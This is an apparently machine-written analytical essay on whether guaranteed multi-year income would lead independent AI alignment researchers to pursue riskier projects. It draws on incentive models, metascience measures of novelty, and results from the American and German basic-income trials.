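# Does a Secure Income Lead Independent AI Safety Researchers to Take Bolder Research Bets?

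## The question, and how a bold research bet can be recognised

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, universities or specialised institutes. Others are independent, with no such employer, and live on savings or on grants that often last a year or less. One proposal is to guarantee some of these independent researchers a modest income for several years, in the hope that they would take bolder research bets. A bold bet here is a project that will probably yield nothing but has a small chance of yielding something of great value. No known trial has tested the proposal on alignment researchers, so the evidence has to come from people in roughly comparable positions, such as artists on a basic income and professors with tenure.

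A researcher on a twelve-month grant has to apply for the next one long before the money runs out, because funders take weeks or months to decide, and the application has to contain some results. One participant in *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good), described planning a one-year grant so as to have something to show after about six months. A project that needs eighteen months before anyone can tell whether it is working is too slow for this schedule, but it would fit into three guaranteed years. Even with that guarantee, the researcher might carry on with the old project in greater comfort instead.

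The participants in that discussion disagreed about what longer funding would do. One suggested a multi-year basic income, so that motivated people could do the work they think most valuable without compromising to make it explainable to a funder. Another objected that the places with the most job security, such as government offices and tenured faculties, are the least productive per person, and that promising $300,000 to one established researcher for three years prevents newcomers from competing for that money in the second and third years. Someone replied by asking for evidence and citing research that links insecure work to lower productivity and worse health. They mostly argued about productivity, which can change without anyone becoming bolder.

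Some alignment researchers run experiments, such as training a model to deceive and then trying to detect the deception from its internal calculations. Others do conceptual or mathematical work, such as asking what it would mean for a system to accept correction. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to a fund for independent alignment research, one reason it gave was to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. The researcher's living costs may be most of the budget for conceptual work. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a former independent researcher's account of a four-year attempt to enter the field, lists funding as the main requirement because it makes everything else possible.

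### Four things that funders give together

A secure income is confidence that one can pay one's living costs for a known period, whatever the current project yields. It usually comes with other benefits. Funders often add money for the work itself, which pays for computing time or an assistant and so allows projects that the researcher could not do before. They may also free the researcher from assessment, so that nobody reviews the work for some years, or the reviews have no consequences. A selective award also carries prestige, which attracts collaborators and makes a public failure less damaging.

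The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports leading biomedical scientists, gives all four. According to Nintil, a blog that examined the best-known study of the scheme, an HHMI investigator gets roughly a million dollars a year for a seven-year term. The institute renews more than 80% of investigators, funds a two-year wind-down for the rest, and conducts a rather lenient first review. It appoints only about twenty people a year, so the title is a distinction. If these scientists then do more daring work than their peers, the cause may be the long salary, the research budget, the gentle review or the title. Comparing them with ordinary grant-holders can at best show the effect of the whole package. Isolating the effect of the income would require studying people who received it without the rest.

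Short grants make security and assessment especially hard to separate, because the renewal decision is also the review. A funder could still separate them by guaranteeing three years of pay and discussing progress every month with no effect on that pay. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed nearly the reverse, a month-to-month grant that continues by default while the researcher sends regular updates. Another observed that many people prefer a job they expect to keep, but could lose at two weeks' notice, to a one-year contract for which they must reapply. They apparently feel more secure in the job, even though the contract gives more legal protection. A researcher's choice of project presumably depends on how secure the researcher feels, which the length of the contract indicates only roughly.

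### What has to happen between the income and the discovery

For the proposal to work, the guaranteed income must first reduce the researcher's fear of failure or free up time that used to go into applications and side jobs. The researcher must then choose a different project than they otherwise would have. That project must be riskier or more original, since people can also use their freedom to do something easier. Finally, some of the riskier projects must prove valuable, or the funder has only paid for more failures. If, for illustration, each of these four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 24% chance.

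A secure income might early on give researchers more hours, more output and greater wellbeing. These are all worth having, but they don't show that a researcher is taking bolder bets. A researcher who saves six weeks of application-writing may use the time for one more paper of the usual kind. Boldness may even reduce output, because failed projects often leave nothing to publish.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, define scientific risk using a mathematical model in which every study has an outcome of value *v*, with *v* = 0 if the outcome is unpublishable. A project's risk *r* is the probability that *v* = 0 when the researcher makes a full effort. A higher *r* also means a higher average value among publishable outcomes. To take invented numbers, a safe project with *r* = 0.1 and a value of 10 on success is worth 9 on average, while a bold one with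 *r* = 0.9 and a value of 100 on success is worth 10. The bold project is better for the field, but it has a 90% chance of producing nothing publishable. The condition of full effort matters because outsiders can observe neither effort nor risk. As Gross and Bergstrom point out, a project may fail because it was risky or because the researcher was lazy.

Risk is also different from novelty, which is how unusual a piece of work is compared with what came before. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of the idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which was novel and went against decades of medical opinion but was fairly simple to test. The paper also analyses 103,164 grant periods at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. On each of four measures of risk, the renewal rate for the riskiest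 tenth of grants was between 4 and 11 percentage points lower than for the safest tenth, while novel grants had a higher renewal rate. A scheme could therefore raise novelty scores among its researchers without leading any of them to take more risks.

### Measures of novelty and risk

The most common measure of novelty looks for rare combinations of cited sources. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2013. It takes every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compares how often that pair occurs across the literature with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. The result is a *z*-score:

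*z* = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count

If a pair of journals would be expected to appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 20, but appears together only 40 times, then *z* = −3 and the combination is unusual. A paper has many such pairs, so analysts use the tenth percentile of their *z*-scores, which is near the unusual end. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls a paper novel if that value is below zero. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) describes a later variant that identifies new journal pairs and weights them by how hard they were to bring together.

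It is not settled how well these scores match experts' judgement. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) compared both with experts' assessments; its results supported the Uzzi type of score but cast doubt on the variant. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) got less favourable results for the Uzzi score and found that a measure based on papers' text agreed better with experts' labels. So a modest change in a reference-based score is weak evidence that someone's research has become more original.

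Other measures track how far researchers move from their own earlier work. Tripodi and colleagues link a professor's papers when they share references, use an algorithm to sort them into clusters, and count a cluster that appears only after tenure as a new topic. Azoulay and Greenblatt count the share of subject-term pairs in a grant's papers that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. Both methods detect a change of direction, which is not always the bolder choice, and a researcher who persisted with a risky idea would look cautious on either. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of James Allison, who persisted with one approach to cancer treatment, blocking a receptor that restrains the immune system, when clinicians were sceptical and drug companies uninterested. The resulting drug won approval in 2011, and Allison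 shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

A measure closer to the idea of a bet is the share of hits and flops. A hit is a paper among the most cited of its field and year (the top 5% in the work of Tripodi and colleagues), and a flop is one that hardly anybody cites. Here are two invented researchers with ten papers each, where a hit needs more than 100 citations and a flop has fewer than five:

| | Citations of each paper | Average | Hits | Flops |
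|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher B | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 10, 180 | 20 | 1 | 8 |

The averages are identical, but B's record is what one would expect from somebody who takes bold bets. A careless researcher who was lucky once could have the same record, so the spread of results is only a clue. Azoulay and Greenblatt use a simple measure of spread, the gap between a grant's most and least cited papers after adjusting for age. That gap tends to widen with the number of papers, because twenty draws from any distribution usually include a higher maximum and a lower minimum than five. An income that only raised output could therefore look like one that raised risk-taking, unless the analyst corrects for the number of papers. The worst failures are also missing from the measure, because failed projects often go unpublished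 (Azoulay and Greenblatt; Franzoni and Stephan).

One can also ask researchers directly. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding scheme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some would pursue more ambitious programmes or test ideas that others thought unlikely to succeed. Such answers can reveal abandoned plans that do not appear in any publication record. But researchers can easily describe themselves as bold, and those who hope for longer grants have a reason to do so.

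Citations are a poor measure of boldness in alignment work. Much of this work appears as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that the usual citation databases do not cover. Even the formal papers are hard to survey because, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes, researchers widely upload work quickly and bypass peer review. Azoulay and Greenblatt could measure changes of topic because professional indexers assign standard subject terms to medical papers, but independent alignment research has no such indexing. Citations to unconventional work also take years to accumulate, perhaps longer than the income would last.

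Expert readers are the obvious substitute, though their ratings need careful interpretation. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) examined papers that reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference had agreed were very high or very low in novelty. The ratings matched the decision to accept or reject the paper in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty, which suggests that the reviewers were largely rating quality. A much larger exercise is more encouraging. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) reports that over 41,000 experts rated 37,480 papers and 30 teams then tried to predict the ratings. An AI tool that reads full texts and references came closest. Such a tool could in principle read a forum post, but the contest covered only academic papers. RAND Europe's *Metascience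 Novelty Indicators Challenge* page also lists perverse incentives among the risks of using such scores, and researchers who know the scoring rule may write to score well on it.

### Telling the effect of an income from the choice of people

Even a perfect measure of boldness would not show why people who received a secure income were bolder than others. The income may have made them bolder (a treatment effect), or the scheme may have attracted or selected people who were already bold (a selection effect).

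Random assignment deals with this by choosing who gets the payment by lottery. With enough people, the winners and the losers (the control group) differ at first only by chance, so if a later difference between them is too large to be due to chance, the payment caused it.

When there is no lottery, the analyst can use matching, which compares each recipient with a non-recipient of similar age, field and record. Matching can correct only for differences recorded in the data. Nintil calculates that, before the award had any effect, the 73 investigators in the HHMI study had on average 2.3 times as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the 393 prize-winning scientists in the comparison group.

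A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a change in the law, that makes some people's income more secure than others' for reasons unrelated to their ambitions. Its reliability depends on whether those reasons really are unrelated.

Some studies instead follow the same people before and after their position changes. This removes fixed differences between individuals but does not rule out the effects of other changes over the same years, so Tripodi and colleagues describe their results on novelty after tenure as correlational. A lottery allows a fair comparison between winners and losers, but if the winners receive a salary, a research budget and a title, the effect of the salary cannot be separated from that of the other two.

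## Why a secure income might, or might not, change what a researcher tries

A salary alone can make researchers bolder only if it changes what they stand to gain or lose by trying something new. Economists call continuing with a method known to work "exploitation" and trying one of unknown worth "exploration". In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modeled an employee who faces this choice and an employer who cannot see what the employee is doing, and worked out which contract would lead the employee to explore.

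### A known method and an untried one

In Manso's model a person works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The known method succeeds with a fixed probability *p*₁. Nobody knows the untried method's probability of success, *p*₂, so the person can only form an expectation of it and revise that expectation after a trial. Manso assumes that

E[*p*₂] < *p*₁ < E[*p*₂ | one success]

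The untried method is less promising than the known one at first, but a single success makes it more promising. The person can use the known method throughout, or try the untried one once, then keep it if it succeeds and go back to the known one if it fails.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The untried method is either very good, succeeding 90% of the time, or poor, succeeding 10% of the time, and the chance that it is very good is only 1/4. Its expected success rate is then ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.30. One success raises the chance that the method is the good one to 3/4, and its expected success rate to 0.70. Over two periods the trial yields 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.86 expected successes, while the known method yields 1.00. With more periods the comparison changes:

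| Half-year periods | Known method only | Try the new one once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one year) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 4 (two years) | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 5 (two and a half years) | 2.50 | 2.54 |
| 6 (three years) | 3.00 | 3.10 |

The trial costs 0.20 successes in the first period and gains 0.06 in each later one, because there is a 30% chance of ending up with a method that is 0.20 better. It therefore needs at least four later periods to pay for itself. A one-year grant discourages the trial and two and a half years favour it. (The rule in the table is slightly too rigid. A researcher who also drops the new method if it fails straight after its first success can expect 2.02 successes in two years, which is just enough.)

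For the two-period case Manso gives the general condition. Exploring is worthwhile if

E[*p*₂] ≥ *p*₁ − *p*₁*d* / (1 + *d*)

where *d* is how much better than the known method the new one looks after one success. Here *d* = 0.2, so over a single year the untried method would need an expected success rate of about 0.42, and it has 0.30. The gains in the table are small even at three years, and a method with worse odds would need longer still. Extra time changes the choice only for projects that were already close to being worth a try.

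The field has more to gain from the trial than the researcher does. Manso notes that it is worth sacrificing more early output in a team, since everyone can adopt a method that works. If the researcher and three colleagues could all switch to the new method, together they would gain 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 in a single later period, more than the 0.20 lost. A funder who cares about the whole field may therefore want a trial that a researcher with a one-year grant has good reason to avoid.

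### Paying for late success

Manso then adds a funder who sees the results but not the method, and a researcher who may also do nothing at all. The funder can make pay depend on the whole sequence of results. Rewarding early success would be a mistake, because the known method is more likely to produce it. Early failure is better evidence that the researcher used the untried method. In the example, it is 1.4 times as likely with the untried method as with the known one (0.7 against 0.5), while two successes in a row are only 0.84 times as likely (0.21 against 0.25). In such cases, if the researcher would otherwise stay with the known method, the cheapest contract includes a bonus for failing early. That bonus alone would attract idlers, so the contract also pays for two successes in a row. Somebody who fails and then succeeds earns more than somebody who succeeds and then fails.

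The funder has to commit to this in advance. Manso proves that when the aim is exploration, a series of one-period contracts always costs more than a long-term contract, and may not work at any price. Rewarding success in the first period leads the researcher to use the known method, while rewarding failure leads the researcher to do nothing. When the aim is to exploit the known method, one-period contracts do just as well as long ones.

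Job security has a less clear effect in the model. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also discourages exploration, since both make early failure more likely. If the researcher is mainly tempted to idle, the funder gains by dismissing people more readily than their future prospects alone would justify. If the researcher is mainly tempted to use the safe method, the funder gains by committing to keep people on after a failure, even when dismissing them would then be better for the funder. Manso gives tenure as an example of such a commitment. The researcher also needs prompt feedback to know when to give up on a bad method, but the feedback should not lead to punishment. Monthly conversations that have no effect on pay would meet this need.

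Most research funders don't offer a secure income. Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, point out that most American life-science laboratories depend on continually renewing government grants that last three to five years, and that fear of failing at the next renewal may steer scientists towards safer work. If renewal depends on counting publications, scientists may also persist with weak projects just to get a paper out. But Azoulay and Li also describe the case for funding in stages, as venture capitalists do. An investor who starts with a little money can take a chance on an uncertain project and abandon it if it shows no promise. The money that would pay one researcher for three years could instead pay three researchers for a first year. Short grants may therefore make a funder more willing to take chances on people, while making each of those people more cautious in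 their work.

A guaranteed income provides only part of Manso's contract. It protects the researcher from early failure and is committed for several years, but it pays the same after two successes as after two failures. The reward for late success would have to come from elsewhere, such as a better job, the respect of colleagues or the pleasure of finding something out. The pay scheme in the laboratory experiment that Manso cites in support of the model included a reward for late success, so the result does not carry over directly to a guaranteed income.

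### What an income floor does to the fear of failure

An income guarantee also changes how much a failure hurts. Suppose a funder renews researchers who do safe work with probability 0.9 and those who do bold work with probability 0.5. A researcher earns $60,000 a year if renewed and $15,000 from odd jobs if not. Suppose too that the researcher has logarithmic utility, which means that equal percentage changes in income matter equally, so that going from $15,000 to $30,000 is worth as much as going from $30,000 to $60,000. The personal cost of choosing the bold project is the extra chance of losing the grant multiplied by the utility lost:

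(0.9 − 0.5) × (ln 60,000 − ln 15,000) = 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.55

To this researcher, the safe project is worth as much as a certain income of about $52,200, and the bold one as much as a certain $30,000. If someone guarantees the researcher at least $40,000, the difference between the two projects in expected utility from income becomes 0.4 × ln(60,000/40,000) = 0.16. The equivalent certain incomes are then about $57,600 and $49,000, so the gap shrinks from $22,200 to $8,600.

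A general rise in pay would leave the researcher better off but just as cautious. If both incomes rose by half, to $90,000 and $22,500, their ratio would still be four and the penalty for boldness would still be 0.55. Caution here depends on the relative gap between income after success and income after failure, so a modest but secure income could in theory encourage boldness more than a generous grant that may end.

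The income floor must also outlast the renewal decision. If it ends in the same month, the researcher again faces a fall to $15,000, and the loss returns to 0.55. In the last year of a three-year scheme, researchers would probably go back to work that looks good in an application.

The 40-point gap in renewal rates is invented, and the real one may be smaller. With a gap of 10 points, the loss from boldness is only 0.14 without a floor and 0.04 with one, so a floor could not remove much fear. But Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risky work was larger for new investigators, and many independent researchers also have short records. They may also fear a larger penalty than funders impose, and that fear influences their choices.

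Even a perfect income floor would only remove the loss of utility from choosing the bold project. The researcher would still need a positive reason to prefer it. If *b* is the value of that reason, in the same units of utility, then with the original numbers a researcher with *b* above 0.55 takes the bold project even without the floor, and one with *b* below 0.16 takes the safe project even with it. The floor changes the choice only for researchers between those values, and the theory doesn't show how many there are.

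### Freed time

A secure income can also free time otherwise spent on grant applications and paid side work. If applications take six weeks a year, three guaranteed years would save eighteen weeks, or about two-thirds of one half-year period in the example above. Using that time on the known method would add about 0.35 expected successes, more than the 0.20 lost at first by trying the new method.

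A researcher with more time won't necessarily try the new method. The extra weeks are just as useful for the known method, so someone who wants as many successes as possible ranks the two as before. Freed time matters more to someone who has to produce a minimum of presentable work and can take risks only with the time left over. Eighteen weeks may be all the time that person has for exploring. Giving up two days of teaching a week, unlike giving up application-writing, also gives a researcher longer uninterrupted stretches, which some conceptual work may need.

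### Less effort when failure costs less

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care or make less effort because somebody else bears the cost. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, sets out the trade-off in a simple model. A project's result is the worker's effort plus luck. The employer sees only the result, and pays a salary plus a share *α* of it. A larger share encourages effort but exposes the worker to more luck. The best share is

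*α* = 1 / (1 + *rkσ*²)

where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *k* how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and *σ*² the variance of the luck. If *r* and *k* are both 1 and the variance is 1, the worker should get half of the result. If the variance is 4, as it might be in more speculative work, the share falls to a fifth, and effort falls with it.

Holmström and Manso both conclude that funders should tolerate failure in innovative work, but for different reasons. Holmström argues that results are a noisy measure of effort, so it is wasteful to make a risk-averse person's living depend on them. In Manso's model, even a researcher who doesn't mind risk needs protection from early failure, because exploration usually fails at first. Holmström's argument implies that a nearly flat income is about right for very uncertain research, whereas Manso's model requires adding a reward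 for late success.

A completely flat income sets *α* to zero, and the worker in Holmström's model then makes no effort. Real researchers who chose a badly paid field out of concern about AI are unlikely to behave like that, but a secure income could still make them work somewhat less hard. Holmström's remedy is closer supervision, "lest tolerance translates into slack", and he observes that fixed salaries are more common in offices than in jobs done at home, where people have more ways to spend their time. Independent researchers often work alone and without a manager, the conditions in which a fixed income gives a funder the least assurance of effort.

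Supervision could bring back some of the caution that the income was meant to remove, depending largely on what the supervisor looks at. Manso notes that a funder who has some information about what people are doing should use it alongside their results. A mentor who reads a researcher's notes every month can see that the researcher is working, even when the work isn't succeeding. But Holmström expects people in regular contact to grow lenient with one another, which would make the mentor's judgement less reliable. He sees a partial solution in venture capital, where the supervisor has money at stake, but a charity's grant officer usually does not.

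### Reputation

People on a fixed income still have a reason to work hard if their future income depends on their reputation. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982, Holmström modelled a manager whose pay this year is fixed but who works to look able, because future pay depends on how able other people think the manager is. Such career concerns weaken the worry about idleness, because a researcher with three years of guaranteed income will want a job, a grant or collaborators in the fourth.

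Career concerns also weaken the case for a secure income. Holmström argued that they can set a manager's attitude to risk against the employer's interests, and mentioned the common complaint that younger managers are too cautious. A researcher with a secure income can still be embarrassed by two years of work that comes to nothing. Suppose the damage to reputation from failing to win renewal is as bad for the researcher as the fall in income from $60,000 to $15,000. The total penalty for boldness is then 0.4 × (1.39 + 1.39) = 1.11, and a $40,000 floor lowers it only to 0.4 × (0.41 + 1.39) = 0.72. The floor removes about a third of the penalty, compared with 70% when income was the only concern.

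It is less clear whether new or established researchers have more reputation to lose. In Holmström's model, observers combine what they already believe with each new result. If their initial belief is about as reliable as one result, the first result gets half the weight in their new opinion and the tenth only one-eleventh, so a failure harms a newcomer most. By contrast, in Douglas Diamond's model, which Holmström describes in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, firms take risks when they are new and pay high interest on their loans, and become careful once a good record has earned them a low rate that they don't want to lose. Researchers could fit either model. Somebody with no reputation may feel free to try anything, or may feel that the first published result will decide whether anyone reads the second.

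### People who would be bold anyway

A scheme that offers little money and a lot of freedom will appeal most to people who want freedom. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, build a model on that preference for freedom. They cite Scott Stern, who studied biologists with several job offers and found that employers paid substantially less for jobs that let people pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish. In the model, a firm can tell its scientists what to work on but has to pay them extra for it, while a university pays less and cannot stop them from working on something else.

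Whether directing scientists or leaving them free is better value depends on how far the research is from a product. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. When only the last stage remains, a scientist's salary hardly matters and the firm should keep everybody on the task. At the first stage, the other nine have perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, so success is worth only about $10 million. The firm's directed scientist costs $200,000 a year and the university's free scientist costs $100,000. To add some invented numbers to theirs, suppose that practical work has a 3% chance of completing a stage, and that a free scientist has a 75% chance of preferring the practical work. The expected net return at the first stage is then 0.03 × $10 million − $200,000 = $100,000 for the directed scientist, and 0.75 × 0.03 × $10 million − $100,000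 = $125,000 for the free one. At the last stage, freedom would forfeit a quarter of an expected $300 million.

The argument supports using low-paid researchers who choose their own projects for early-stage problems, and much conceptual work on alignment is at an early stage. It doesn't show that freedom makes researchers bolder, because the free scientists in the model do whatever they enjoy more, which may be a familiar puzzle with little value to anyone else. A group of them may still explore a wider range of projects than a firm would. Aghion and colleagues show that when an idea leads both to a quick application and to a distant but more valuable one, a firm paying high salaries may put all its scientists on the quick one, while free scientists would make some progress on each.

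If researchers already value freedom highly, any effect of a secure income on their choice of bets will be hard to find. People who gave up a better-paid job to pursue their own ideas may already have a *b* well above 0.55. Manso's model includes a similar case, in which the researcher finds the known method so tedious that the funder only has to keep them from being idle. In that case, they would make the same kind of bet on a short grant, and the guarantee would mainly allow them to stay in the field or join it, which could still be worth paying for.

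### Can scarcity force invention?

Some people would expect a secure income to make research less original. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) cite theories and some evidence from management research and social psychology that limited resources can encourage creative or entrepreneurial thinking. They also mention a finding that small research teams, which presumably have less money, produce a disproportionate share of the work that disrupts a field. But small teams differ from large ones in many other ways. Lacking equipment also differs from lacking rent money, because a researcher without a large computing budget may have to think of a cheaper experiment, while one who cannot pay the rent has to find other work.

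An income floor reduces the difference between winning and losing a grant, so it weakens whatever incentive the grant process creates. In the example, that incentive was to be cautious. But suppose a newcomer has a 30% chance of winning a grant with competent, ordinary work and a 40% chance with a striking idea. Without a floor, the striking idea has an advantage of 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and a $40,000 floor cuts that to 0.04. A secure income could therefore make some people less adventurous in a field where funders look for originality and many applicants are competing. A striking idea may help less at renewal if it is also risky, since Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk tended to be sharper for more novel research.

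### Predictions

The mechanisms differ in who should respond to a secure income and in what they should do differently:

| What matters most | Who should change most | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing income | People with few savings and no partner's salary | More failed projects and more major successes, until the guarantee nears its end |
| A longer horizon | People whose projects need more than a year | More new methods and slow projects, mostly started early in the guarantee |
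| Freed time | People with side jobs or many applications to write | More hours and more output, with little change in the kind of project |
| Moral hazard | People whose work nobody follows closely | Fewer hours, less output and no more major successes than before |
| Fear for reputation | People whose standing is already safe | Little change from income alone, more when protection from judgement comes with it |
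| A taste for freedom | Hardly anyone | Applicants already bolder than their peers before the first payment |
| Scarcity as a spur | People who had relied on striking ideas to win grants | Less original work once the payments start |

More failed projects could mean that researchers are taking bolder bets or that they are working less hard. Only the number of major successes can distinguish the two, so Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, counted both major successes and failures among Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists. A taste for freedom affects only who seeks a secure income, and awarding that income by lottery among applicants would remove this selection effect.

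## Randomised trials of basic income

A basic income is a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work, and can spend as they like. Researchers in several countries have used lotteries to decide who gets one. Their trials recorded whether people started a business, changed jobs, returned to study or became more willing to take risks with money, all of which have something in common with taking a bolder research bet. The trials did not recruit researchers or measure how bold anyone's projects were.

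### More interest in business, but few extra businesses

OpenResearch, an American non-profit, studied 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois between 2020 and 2023. Two charities paid 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000, the control group, $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the participants were 21 to 40 years old and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by about 40%. Some 58% had a job at the start and 20% had a degree. About 96% answered the final survey, so dropouts can hardly have distorted the results.

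The team measured willingness to take financial risks by asking participants about it and by having them choose repeatedly between safer and riskier options for real money. Recipients became significantly more willing to take risks than the control group. They also became more interested in running a business. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that the payments raised the share of people with a business idea by 3 percentage points over the whole trial and by nearly 5 points in the third year, when 63% of recipients and 57% of the control group had one.

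The estimated effect on the share of people who started a business was close to zero, though the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extended to an increase of 2.6 percentage points. The estimate grew over time and was just short of statistical significance in the third year, so perhaps some recipients needed longer than the trial lasted. The businesses that people started were small. Vivalt and colleagues give the examples of printing T-shirts and buying a vending machine for an apartment block.

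Some groups seem to have responded more. By the third year, 43% of Black recipients said they had ever started or helped start a business, compared with 34% of Black participants in the control group. Among women, the figures were 36% and 31%. OpenResearch's *How Unconditional Cash Transfers Filled The Gap* calls the result for Black recipients exploratory. When analysts look at many groups, a few will show large differences by chance, so a new trial would have to confirm these results before anyone relied on them.

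Recipients with lower household incomes reported more interest in starting a business, but those with higher incomes were more likely to buy materials. One recipient was still writing grant applications to pay for basic equipment such as a cash register. If fear of losing income had been the main obstacle, one would expect the poorest recipients to respond most. Many of them seem to have lacked start-up money, and so to have needed a project budget more than a secure income.

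The payments did not lead people to better jobs or more education either. Vivalt and colleagues asked 35 questions about the quality of people's work and could rule out even small improvements, including a wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were somewhat more likely to say they would accept only interesting or meaningful work, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The payments had no significant effect on degrees. Economists the team surveyed beforehand expected college enrolment to rise by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but the estimated effect in the final year was zero.

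Recipients' employment rate fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to the control group, and their working time fell by about 1.4 hours a week, or roughly 5%. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on any other activity. This supports the worry about moral hazard, although the effect is modest and most of these people were not doing work they had chosen for its own sake. In an exploratory analysis from 2024, recipients with a degree cut back less than those without one. They also earned less than before from self-employment and casual online work, so if anything the money seems to have moved them towards ordinary jobs.

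### Job changes in Germany

The German trial, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, paid €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from 2021. Its recipients were closer to independent researchers in that almost all of them had work and all of them lived alone at the start, so nobody else in the household had a claim on the money. They were aged 21 to 40, with net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. Jürgen Schupp, one of the researchers, said in an interview published as UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth* that the team expected the largest effects in this group because high earners would be less likely to change their behaviour for another €1,200 a month.

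Basic Income Pilot Project's *The real effects of basic income*, on the trial's own website, gives the number of recipients as 122, as does DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that led the study. The scientific papers give 107, the number in the randomised comparison, which excludes the other 15. For this comparison, the researchers sorted volunteers into 53 blocks of similar people, drew two recipients by lot from each block, and added one more. They compared these 107 recipients with 1,580 other people. Outcomes based on social-security records cover only 99 recipients, because not everyone agreed to let the researchers use their records.

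The published accounts also conflict on whether recipients changed jobs more often. The Basic Income Pilot Project states that a significantly higher percentage of recipients than of the control group did so, mostly in the first 18 months. The German broadcaster DW repeated this and suggested that a financial backup had helped people change jobs. But *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports no effect on job changes. Averaged over the three years, 20.8% of recipients and 24.8% of the control group were working for a new employer. Recipients also looked for other work less, sending about one application every six months while the control group sent one and a half.

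The paper is a better guide than the website because its figures on job changes come from employers' reports to the social-security system, not from what participants remember or choose to tell researchers. Bernhard and colleagues reported the same result in a new version in March 2026, almost a year after the first press reports. The website may be counting something broader, such as a new position with the same employer, which the records would miss. The records also leave out civil servants and the self-employed, but the survey showed no overall rise in self-employment. On the best evidence available, recipients were at least as likely as other people to stay in their jobs.

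However, the estimates are imprecise. The table shows the three German outcomes most directly related to risk, in percentage points. The ranges are based on the standard errors that Bernhard and colleagues report. The last column shows the smallest true effect that a trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range | Smallest effect the trial would probably detect |
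|---|---|---|---|
| Working for a new employer | −4.0 | −10.5 to +2.5 | 9.2 |
| Self-employed | +0.3 | −4.4 to +5.0 | 6.7 |
| In training or education | +2.6 | −2.7 to +7.9 | 7.6 |

A large increase in job changes is therefore unlikely, but the payments could have led one in 25 recipients to become self-employed without the researchers being able to detect it. The increase in training is equally uncertain. It corresponds to about three more of the 107 recipients studying than would have without the payments.

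Recipients felt freer than the control group. When Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, asked people how autonomous they felt in their own lives, recipients scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to above 63% of it. Basic Income Pilot Project's *Self-determination* reports that the increase was mainly among women. When the payments ended, the researchers asked recipients an open-ended question about what difference the money had made, and 72% mentioned financial security, 37% changes in work or education and 25% more freedom of choice. On average, though, recipients did not use their greater freedom to change employers or work for themselves.

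The German evidence on risk-taking is more limited. Free Malaysia Today's *Universal basic income does not stop people from working, study finds* (2025) reported that recipients' psychological traits and political convictions had not changed. The two German papers focus on work and wellbeing, so the American participants' choices with real money remain the clearest measure of willingness to take risks.

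### Relief from stress during and after the payments

If a secure income makes people bolder by calming their fear of failure, the calm has to last long enough for them to start and finish an uncertain project. In the American trial it didn't. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) found a large fall in stress at first, but no improvement in mental health after the first year. OpenResearch likewise reports that the relief had faded by the second year, when recipients still had at least a year of payments to come. Guaranteed payments evidently do not ensure that people keep feeling secure.

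In Germany the improvement lasted. Recipients were less stressed throughout the three years, and their score on a combined index of mental health and wellbeing was 0.38 standard deviations higher than the control group's. The difference was 0.33 six months after the last payment and 0.36 after eighteen months, so on average 91% of the improvement remained. WU Vienna's press release *Basic Income* (2026) gives a figure of around 80% for wellbeing and freedom of decision together, more than a year after the payments. Satisfaction with work rose only in the second half of the trial, and that increase also lasted.

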